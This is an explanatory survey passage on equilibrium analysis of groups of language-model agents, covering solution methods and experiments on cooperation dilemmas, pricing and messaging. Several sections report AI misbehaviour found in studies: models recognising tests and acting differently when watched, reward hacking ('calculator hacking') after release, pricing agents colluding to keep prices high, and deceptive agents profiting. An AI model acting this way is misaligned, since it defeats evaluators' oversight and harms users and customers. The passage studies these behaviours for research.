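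Larger groups behave very differently. With 64 players and a threshold of 32, a group in universal defection needs 31 mistakes before another player would want to cooperate. But a group with exactly 32 cooperators can start to collapse after a single mistake. If 1% of revisions are mistakes, cooperation lasts about 400 revisions on average, or six to seven per player. In the long run, the group therefore spends nearly all its time in universal defection.

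A state is *stochastically stable* if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as mistakes become vanishingly rare. Wellman and colleagues trace the use of these states for choosing among equilibria to work by Young in 1993. Unlike Nash equilibrium, this method always gives a unique answer, which does not depend on where the population starts. But the starting state can still matter for deployed agents, because the service may end long before they reach their long-run behaviour.

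*α-Rank*, a related method from 2019, ranks strategies by their long-run success. It models a population in which everyone uses the same strategy until a rare mutant tries another, which either takes over or dies out. The parameter α controls how strongly a higher payoff improves the mutant's chances. The method calculates how much of the time the population uses each strategy, and repeats the calculation for different values of α until the ranking settles. Wellman and colleagues give an example that ranks 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different points in its training. A version saved 86.4% of the way through came fifth, ahead of several with more training.

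When α-Rank compares strategies in this way, everyone uses the same strategy almost all the time, so it cannot represent a lasting split between two cooperators and two defectors. A version with a separate population for each player can represent such splits, but it has one state for every assignment of strategies to players. With 100 players and four strategies, that is 4^100 states unless the analyst groups equivalent assignments.

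### Strategies the analyst left out

An equilibrium of an empirical game is an equilibrium only among the strategies in that game. Wellman and colleagues use a two-player game with four strategies to show how misleading such an equilibrium can be. The table gives the payoff to a player using each strategy.

| Strategy | Opponent uses 1 | Opponent uses 2 | Opponent uses 3 | Opponent uses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
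| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

An analyst who knows only strategy 1 finds that both players use it and earn 1. In the full game, a player could switch to strategy 4 and earn 4, so the true regret is 3. After the analyst adds strategy 2, both players use it in equilibrium, and switching to strategy 4 would raise a player's payoff from 2 to 6, a regret of 4. Adding strategy 3 raises the true regret to 5, and it falls to zero only when the analyst adds strategy 4. At every stage the empirical game has an exact equilibrium with an empirical regret of zero, so the analyst can't tell from these results that the first three predictions are wrong, or that they are getting worse.

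Considering more strategies can only increase a profile's regret or leave it unchanged. A profile's regret in an empirical game is therefore a lower bound on its regret in the full game, apart from sampling error.

Testing an extra strategy often takes little computation. In the three-bidder auction, all bidders offer 0.3 of a good's added value in equilibrium, and each earns 51.5. Wellman and colleagues also simulated a bidder who offers 0.4 while the other two offer 0.3. That bidder earned 50.48, so offering 0.3 is still an equilibrium when 0.4 is allowed. Averaging the payoffs for 0.3 and 0.5 would have given an estimate of 47.85. They do not report a test of 0.2.

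*Automated strategy generation* searches for new strategies instead of relying on the analyst to think of them. A common version, the *double oracle* method, works as follows:

1. Find an equilibrium among the current strategies.
2. Search the full set of possible strategies for the one that earns the most against that equilibrium.
3. Add it to the game and repeat until the search finds no worthwhile improvement.

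In the four-strategy game, the method starts with strategy 1, and the best reply to it is strategy 4. In the equilibrium of the game with only these two strategies, both players use strategy 4. This is also the equilibrium of the full game, so the method needs to add only one strategy.

Realistic games have too many strategies to try them all in step 2. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead use deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network by trial and error against opponents drawn from a chosen mixture. This mixture can differ from the current equilibrium. A strategy trained only against that equilibrium may do badly against other opponents, so one variant gives every earlier strategy at least a small probability. According to Wellman and colleagues, even adding random strategies greatly sped up the search in a simple auction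 game, and nobody yet knows the best way to choose training opponents.

For language-model assistants, an analyst could have a model write many versions of the instructions, then keep the version that earns the most against opponents drawn from the current equilibrium. Small changes can have large effects, as with the 69 extra words of instructions that Ezaki and colleagues tested. But failing to find an improvement does not prove that none exists. Users and developers will also keep searching after the analyst stops, possibly with newer models.

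Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects the equilibria of a restricted game to those of the full game. Confidence in results from restricted games generally rests on experiments.

### Who adapts, and to what

An equilibrium is a plausible prediction only if someone changes an agent's strategy when another strategy would give a higher payoff. An assistant that slows down after a rejected request is still following the same strategy, because that strategy includes the rule for responding to rejections. Users change an assistant's strategy when they switch models or rewrite its instructions. Developers can change the strategies of many users' assistants at once by updating a model or a default setting.

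The prediction can depend on who adapts. Take the four-player threshold game with b = 2 again, but suppose two developers each control two assistants. Each developer chooses how many of its assistants cooperate, aiming to maximise its own users' total payoff. The table shows the total payoff to a developer's users.

| Own cooperators | Rival has 0 cooperators | Rival has 1 | Rival has 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
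| 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Universal defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its users' total from 2 to 4 by making both its assistants cooperate. If each developer has one assistant cooperate, neither can gain by changing, and the four users together receive the maximum of 10.

Developers might instead care about outperforming each other, for example because customers choose the assistant that gets the most done. Either both developers' users receive the benefit b or none of them do, so the developers' totals differ only because of how many of their assistants defect. Each developer would then make both its assistants defect. The two goals lead to opposite predictions even though the simulated payoffs are the same.

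### Agents that suspect a test

Payoffs measured in a simulation may be wrong if agents can tell they are in one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this could bias results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is testing it, or behave badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

Models can often tell tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for every model the classifiers distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told they were in deployment still put the probability of a test at between 15% and 55%.

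These suspicions matter to an equilibrium analysis if they change what agents do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, distinguishes such changes in behaviour from the ability to recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning.

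*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour, both of which an analyst would need to correct a payoff table.

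A modest change in behaviour can matter near a threshold. If 100 agents each cooperate with probability 0.54 in a simulation, they reach a threshold of 50 cooperators about 82% of the time. That falls to about 13% if each cooperates with probability 0.44 in deployment.

### What deployment logs reveal

Logs from real use can make tests more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. Models suspected a test about as rarely in these replays as in real use.

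The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

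The largest error was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as tools that did not respond as they would in deployment. Without these differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

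This method predicts how a new model behaves in situations that the old model and its users created. Each replay covers a single reply, so it does not capture how users respond to the new model. An equilibrium analysis also has to predict payoffs when many agents change strategy, and those changes create situations that may not appear in the logs.

In the threshold game, for example, if everyone defects, every assistant earns 1 whether b is 2 or 200, so an operator could not learn from the logs how much everyone would gain if enough assistants cooperated. If 80 of 100 assistants always cooperate, the operator can learn the benefit from the logs but not the threshold, which could be anywhere up to 80.

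Even when the logs include both strategies, comparing their payoffs can be misleading. If users send heavy traffic mainly at quiet times, heavy use will appear to cause little delay.

An operator can avoid this problem by experimenting on the real service. At random times, it switches one assistant to another strategy and leaves the others unchanged. The assistant's average payoff under each strategy then estimates the deviation payoffs against the real population, without a simulator. But this can take a lot of data. With 100 assistants, T = 50, b = 20 and opponents who each cooperate just under half the time, cooperating earns about 0.6 more than defecting, but the assistant's payoff has a standard deviation of about 10. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.2, the operator would need about 5,000 independent observations of each strategy.

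Assigning half the assistants to cooperate and half to defect at the same time would give a clear result much sooner, but the result would be wrong because all the assistants share the same outcome. The defectors would earn exactly 1 more every time, however valuable cooperation is.

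## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Researchers have tested language models in many strategic games, but mostly in groups of two to six. Willis and colleagues used the largest groups, with up to 256 agents playing at once. Each agent followed a program that a language model wrote before play began.

### Imitation among 512 users

The 9,216 programs, half collective and half selfish in attitude, come from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each game lasts 20 rounds. In every round, players either cooperate or defect, then learn only how many others cooperated.

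- In the *public goods game*, each player keeps 1 or contributes it. Contributions double in value, and everyone gets an equal share.
- The *collective risk dilemma* is the threshold game with b = 2 and a threshold of half the group.
- In the *common pool resource game*, players harvest a stock that regrows. Defectors harvest twice as much as cooperators, and a round in which everyone defects destroys the stock for good.

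Willis and colleagues first mixed each model's own collective and selfish programs in different proportions. In the public goods game, Gemini's programs did well even when all were selfish, while groups of Claude or GPT programs did much worse once the collective share fell to around 40%. The models ranked differently in the common pool game, where Gemini's programs reached only half of the attainable range with 64 players, even when all were collective.

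The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one of the six pairings of model and attitude. In every generation, each user plays four games in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64. The user then looks at one randomly chosen peer and copies that peer's pairing with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β · (peer's payoff − own payoff))),

where payoffs run from 0 to 1 and β, the strength of selection, is 1. Occasionally a user changes model or attitude at random. Each simulation runs for 2,000 generations, and the results average the last 100 generations of 100 simulations.

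The next table shows the resulting welfare, where 0% is the lowest possible total payoff in the game and 100% is the highest. It includes the sensitivity checks, and its last row gives the welfare if everyone always defected.

| Setting | Public goods, 4 players | Collective risk, 4 | Common pool, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Common pool, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (β = 1, 4 games) | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |
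| 16 games per generation | 63% | 57% | 90% | 4% | 23% | 14% |
| Weaker selection (β = 0.25) | 71% | 67% | 83% | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| Stronger selection (β = 4) | 49% | 56% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 8% |
| Everyone always defects | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 0% |

In groups of 64, welfare in the first two games ends up almost exactly the same as if everyone defected, and everyone defecting is the only symmetric equilibrium of either game when played once. The groups of four do far better than their single-round equilibrium. The share of users with a collective attitude is 40%, 18% and 56% in the three games with four players, and 11%, 9% and 19% with 64. If payoffs had no effect on copying, the share would average 50%.

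Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to lucky groupings, but their sensitivity checks give reason to doubt this. In their explanation, some groups of four happen to contain only collective programs and earn so much that others copy them. However, playing 16 games per generation instead of four averages out most of the luck and hardly changes the results. At β = 1, the copying probability is always between 27% and 73% and rises almost linearly with the payoff gap, so users respond mainly to average payoffs.

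Another possible explanation is that programs in small groups influence one another. In the public goods game, the collective programs of Claude and GPT behave roughly like the rule "cooperate if at least one of the three others did so last round". One cooperator can lead such programs to cooperate in a group of four, but has almost no effect in a group of 64. Contributors also lose less in small groups. A contribution of 1 returns 2/n to the contributor, which leaves a net loss of 0.50 with four players and 0.97 with 64.

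Willis and colleagues simulate imitation and do not compute deviation payoffs or regret, so their final populations need not be equilibria. An equilibrium depends only on payoffs, but the collective share in their 64-player public goods game also depends on the selection strength β, falling from 23% with weak selection to 4% with strong selection.

They also list several limits. Real choices are rarely binary, and real assistants may communicate or revise their strategy during play. The imitation model leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any preference that isn't about payoffs. Each attitude also combines programs written for four different prompt words. In the common pool game, programs written for "collective" were closer to the selfish programs than to the other collective ones, for all three models.

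### What a full equilibrium analysis would cost

With six pairings of model and attitude, a full payoff table has 126 profiles for groups of four and about 11.2 million for groups of 64. If each agent called its model in every round, one 20-round game would take 80 calls with four agents and 1,280 with 64. The next table combines these numbers with Hoeffding's formula, for payoffs between 0 and 1 and the same accuracy and confidence as the earlier examples (ε = δ = 0.05).

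| Task | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 80 calls | 1,280 calls |
| One run of every profile | 10,080 calls | 14 billion calls |
| Full payoff table | 240,000 runs, 19 million calls | 49 billion runs, 62 trillion calls |
| Check of one mixture | 6,580 runs, 530,000 calls | 6,580 runs, 8.4 million calls |

If each call cost a tenth of a cent, the full table for groups of four would cost about $19,000, and the one for groups of 64 about $62 billion. Checking a single mixture in groups of 64 would cost about $8,400. A deviation-preserving reduction from 64 players to four would need 336 profiles and around 820 million calls, which would cost about $820,000. It would also add an approximation error of unknown size.

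Writing strategies as code avoids nearly all of the model calls that would otherwise be needed to play the games. Each program takes two calls to generate, so the whole collection takes about 18,400, plus a few repeats for programs that fail to run. Willis and colleagues generated the programs in one to two days, and each of their three analyses then took a few hours on a server with 32 virtual processors. For each dilemma, the imitation experiment alone involves at least 6.4 million games in groups of 64, or 8.2 billion decisions.

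Even with code, a full table for groups of 64 would take thousands of times as many games as that. But the researchers could have checked whether their populations were close to equilibrium by calculating the regret of the final mixture. This would have taken only 6,580 games, a thousandth of the number they had already simulated for each dilemma.

The savings come from leaving out what a model does when it reads and responds during play. A program can't misread a status page, answer a message or reconsider its approach, and it may do badly in situations its author didn't foresee. A model may also act differently during play than it planned to. Several experiments with live models show how large that difference can be.

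### Whether live agents play equilibrium strategies

Equilibrium predictions are most reliable when one action is best whatever the others do. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas once each, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They told each model to maximise its own points. The five newer models defected almost every time, as theory predicts. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated in about half of its decisions in most of the games.

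Repeating a game can change this behaviour. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested Gemini Pro agents, mostly in pairs, in two games with known equilibria. In one, agents bid for shares of a resource and pay what they bid. In the other, *Cournot competition*, each firm chooses how much to produce, and higher total production lowers everyone's profit per unit. When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they settled at the Nash equilibrium.

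With a longer horizon, the agents moved away from the equilibrium. In one ten-round Cournot game, both agents started at the equilibrium quantity of 5, which earns each 25 per round. By the fifth round both had cut production to 3.75, the level that maximises their joint profit, and earned 28.1 each. These quantities are not an equilibrium of a single round, because an agent that switched alone to 5.625 would earn 31.6. One agent began to increase production in round nine, and in the last round it chose the quantity that was best for itself.

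The bidding experiment is weaker evidence of spontaneous cooperation because the agents read in their prompt that everyone gains if all bids fall together, along with a suggestion to bid well below the equilibrium and advice to punish opponents who took advantage. At the equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5 and each earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9, but an agent that raised its bid to 0.35 would earn 1.21 in that round. The threat of punishment in the prompt is therefore an important part of the strategy.

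Some older models moved closer to equilibrium as play went on. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in ten-round public goods games with three players. The agents knew the number of rounds in advance. An agent that contributed 10 got back between 3.67 and 9.67, so keeping the money was always better in a single round. About 40% to 60% of agents contributed at first, but contributions then fell, and by the last rounds most groups had converged on keeping the money.

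The same study trained a classifier to recognise four well-known strategies in two-player games, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. The classifier was about 94% accurate on artificial data in which 5% of moves were random errors. Among the games it classified with high confidence, always defecting accounted for only 10% of GPT-4o's strategies and 20% of Mistral Large's. Some models also changed how often they defected when all payoffs were multiplied by the same number or when the prompt was switched from English to Vietnamese, although neither change should matter.

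The prediction for mixed equilibria is less intuitive. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests it with a game in which one player, Row, wants both players to pick the same side, while the other, Column, wants them to differ. If Row's prize for a match on the left increases, Row's probabilities should stay the same and Column should choose left less often. An agent that chose left more often as Row because the prize there was larger would fail this test.

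### Contributions that ignore the risk

The most detailed comparison with equilibrium is in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different version of the collective risk dilemma. Each of six players starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, then with probability p all players lose whatever they have kept. An equal split of the target is 20 units per player.

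Everyone contributing nothing is always an equilibrium here. A group that exactly meets the target can be in equilibrium only if p is at least 1/2. If everyone plans to contribute 20 but one player contributes nothing, the pool misses its target and that player expects 40 · (1 − p) instead of 20. At p = 0.9 the player expects 4, a loss of 16 from deviating. At p = 0.1 the player expects 36, so the equal split has a regret of 16.

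Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all six players were copies of one model, every model except Grok contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk. The same behaviour therefore put Gemini's groups almost exactly in equilibrium at high risk and far from it at low risk, so an experiment run only at p = 0.9 would have made Gemini look skilled at strategic play.

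Contributing is a pure loss when there is no risk, yet only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing in that case. One reason is that the basic prompt gave the player no goal. When the researchers added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4, but both still contributed about 20 at a risk of 10%. With this instruction, only Luna adjusted to the size of the risk, contributing an average of 7.7 at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. Extreme caution could explain some contributions at low risk, but not those at zero risk.

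The agents were no better at responding to their partners. In 1,000 games, one live model played with five partners scripted to follow a fixed rule. It made the best possible sequence of moves in only 186 games, and in all of these the best choice was the equal split that most models already favoured.

The researchers also asked some agents which of two plans had the higher payoff, contributing 2 every round or contributing nothing. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing about the same amount. In experiments with prewritten programs, then, a strategy that a model writes after thinking about the game may be better than the one it follows during play.

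Groups of Qwen agents reached the target in only 2% of games because the agents usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Every group that failed this way would have reached the target if its members had contributed 2 again in the last round.

### Imitation and deviation in mixed groups

Huynh and colleagues also mixed two models in groups of six, with one to five agents using the first model. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in every game, but replacing one Gemini agent with a Qwen agent reduced this to 11 of 30 games.

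In this case, an agent can earn more than its peers even though switching to it is unprofitable. Suppose that p = 0.9, Qwen contributes its usual 18 units, and the group succeeds at the same rate of 11 in 30. The Qwen agent would expect about 9.5 and each Gemini agent about 8.6, so a user comparing results within the group would copy Qwen. But a user who switched from Gemini to Qwen would lower their own payoff from 20 to about 9.5. Gemini's groups could therefore be in equilibrium when Qwen is the only alternative, and Gemini could still be replaced if users copy the agent that earns the most in their group.

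The researchers treated the five models as strategies in an empirical game and simulated imitation in populations of different sizes. In a population of six, which forms a single group, selection favoured Qwen, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At p = 0.9, the resulting populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random. With 30 agents who regroup at random, Gemini won at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, because users compared average results across many groups. Seven or eight agents were enough to change the winner, though the result didn't hold under weak selection or when the researchers removed some of the models.

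This is not a full equilibrium analysis either, because it covers only 55 of the 210 profiles that five models and six players can form at each level of risk. Those 55 are the groups with only one or two models, with about ten games each. That is enough to analyze imitation between two models at a time, but not to calculate deviation payoffs when three or more models are in use. Even this partial coverage required roughly 187,000 live decisions.

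### Empirical games that researchers have solved

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a complete analysis. It examines whether firms would choose pricing agents that collude, meaning they keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Two firms with equal costs each choose one of six versions of GPT5-mini, which differ in the strategic advice they receive and the record of earlier games they see at the start.

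Two players and six strategies give only 21 profiles. The researchers ran each profile 40 times and measured payoffs at round 50, for a total of about 84,000 decisions. To save money, they allowed only four price levels, compared with 15 in similar experiments with simpler learning algorithms.

One study of price competition between two firms found three equilibria. In two of them, both firms use the same version of the agent. In the third, each firm randomises between the two versions with probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56. Both versions had records of earlier games against opponents that reward cooperation and punish price cuts, and their profits were close to those of full collusion. Agents with no record of earlier games mostly charged the competitive price.

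Luo and colleagues also report what a firm would lose by using each of the other four versions against the mixed equilibrium. These losses were between 0.047 and 0.059, with margins of error below 0.01, so noise is unlikely to explain the result. But the equilibrium covers only six of the 24 versions they considered. They chose those six to represent different types, so a version they left out might still undercut the colluding ones.

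In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) estimated a smaller game to study the effect of messages. All the agents ran on the open model Gemma-3-12B and were instructed to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. In each game, two agents played 30 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a random error reversed 10% of their moves. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. The next table gives the average payoff per round to an agent of the type in the first column. The numbers fit the paper's results for games with messages.

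| Agent | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The benevolent type has the highest payoff in every column, so the only equilibrium of this table is for everyone to be benevolent. Its advantage over the neutral type is only 0.01 when the opponent is neutral, and a benevolent population was stable in 70% of 2,000 bootstrap samples. Each player gets 1.90 in this equilibrium, less than the 2.33 they would get if everyone were neutral. Without messages, a neutral population was stable in 86% of samples.

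The conclusion about deception reversed in a four-player game in which agents either harvest apples or clean up pollution, and the apples stop growing without enough cleaning. When agents could send messages, a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, while each of the others earned 1.38. Even if four benevolent agents had matched the highest total of any mixed group, 11.50, and shared it equally, each would have earned only about 2.9, so one of them could have more than doubled its earnings by switching to deception. A victim in the two-player game can punish a liar by defecting, but agents who stop cleaning in the larger group also hurt everyone else.

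Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of all six models, to study how welfare depends on the rules of the game. Welfare is scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. It fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in the single-round games but rose from 0.59 to 0.99 when the same partners played repeatedly. It also rose to about 1 when players could delegate their choice to a mediator or agree on binding payments.

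This looks like the opposite of what Willis and colleagues found, but the groups had only two or three players, who could reward or punish each other directly. When agents changed partners every round and could see each new partner's record, average welfare was only between 0.23 and 0.32. Everyone defecting is also still an equilibrium under all these rules, so a population with different initial shares might not reach cooperation.

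Other studies have more data or use equilibrium as a benchmark. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) treats 13 models as strategies and estimates their payoffs from 80,100 simulated two-player games. *Game of Phones* (2026) builds a payoff table from simulated conversations between a phone scammer and an agent that tries to waste the scammer's time, then compares the models' choices with the game's equilibrium. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) scores 13 models by their joint payoff relative to the worst symmetric equilibrium, so agents can score well by not playing an equilibrium.

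### How far symmetry holds in these experiments

In most of the group games, payoffs are symmetric because the researchers gave every agent the same rules, so the experiments don't test whether the users of a real service have similar incentives. They do show that agents can respond to details that don't affect their payoffs. In Cournot competition, for example, a firm's profit depends only on its own production and the total. Yet Yao and colleagues found that groups of more than two agents cooperated as pairs had when they could see every firm's production, but stopped cooperating and behaved erratically when they could see only the total.

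An agent's position can also matter. In the experiments of Huynh and colleagues, agents saw what each seat contributed, and each model occupied a fixed block of seats within a condition. The researchers rotated these blocks between conditions, but they note that they still can't separate the effects of seating from those of group composition. Assigning seats at random in every run would have avoided this problem.

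Tewolde and colleagues made little use of symmetry. They describe running every assignment of models to player positions, which gives 216 combinations in the three-player public goods game. Counting only how many players use each model would have reduced these to 56.

Another difficulty is that, in a real market, two firms may well buy the same pricing agent from the same supplier. In tests with simpler learning algorithms, Luo and colleagues found that agents trained together, or started from identical random settings, could reach more than 80% of full collusion with little or no adaptation. Separately drawn agents using the best symmetric strategy reached about 70%. The researchers excluded the related pairs from their payoff tables so that the results would reflect the firms' choices rather than earlier coordination.

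### Simulated marketplaces and deployed agents

Larger simulations can be more realistic. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. The agents search for one another, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions. The simulation uses artificial customer and business data to measure economic welfare, bias and how vulnerable agents are to manipulation.

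Such a marketplace could supply the payoffs for an empirical game with two roles, customers and businesses. An analyst would have to define a few competing strategies for each role, then estimate their deviation payoffs. Average welfare is not enough to identify an equilibrium, because it can be high even when some agents could gain by changing strategy.

None of these studies compares a calculated equilibrium with what deployed agents later did. In the games of Luo, Tewolde and Tirapongprasert and their colleagues, the equilibrium or long-run population describes which agents users would choose if they responded to payoffs. No real users made that choice, and the researchers selected the available strategies.
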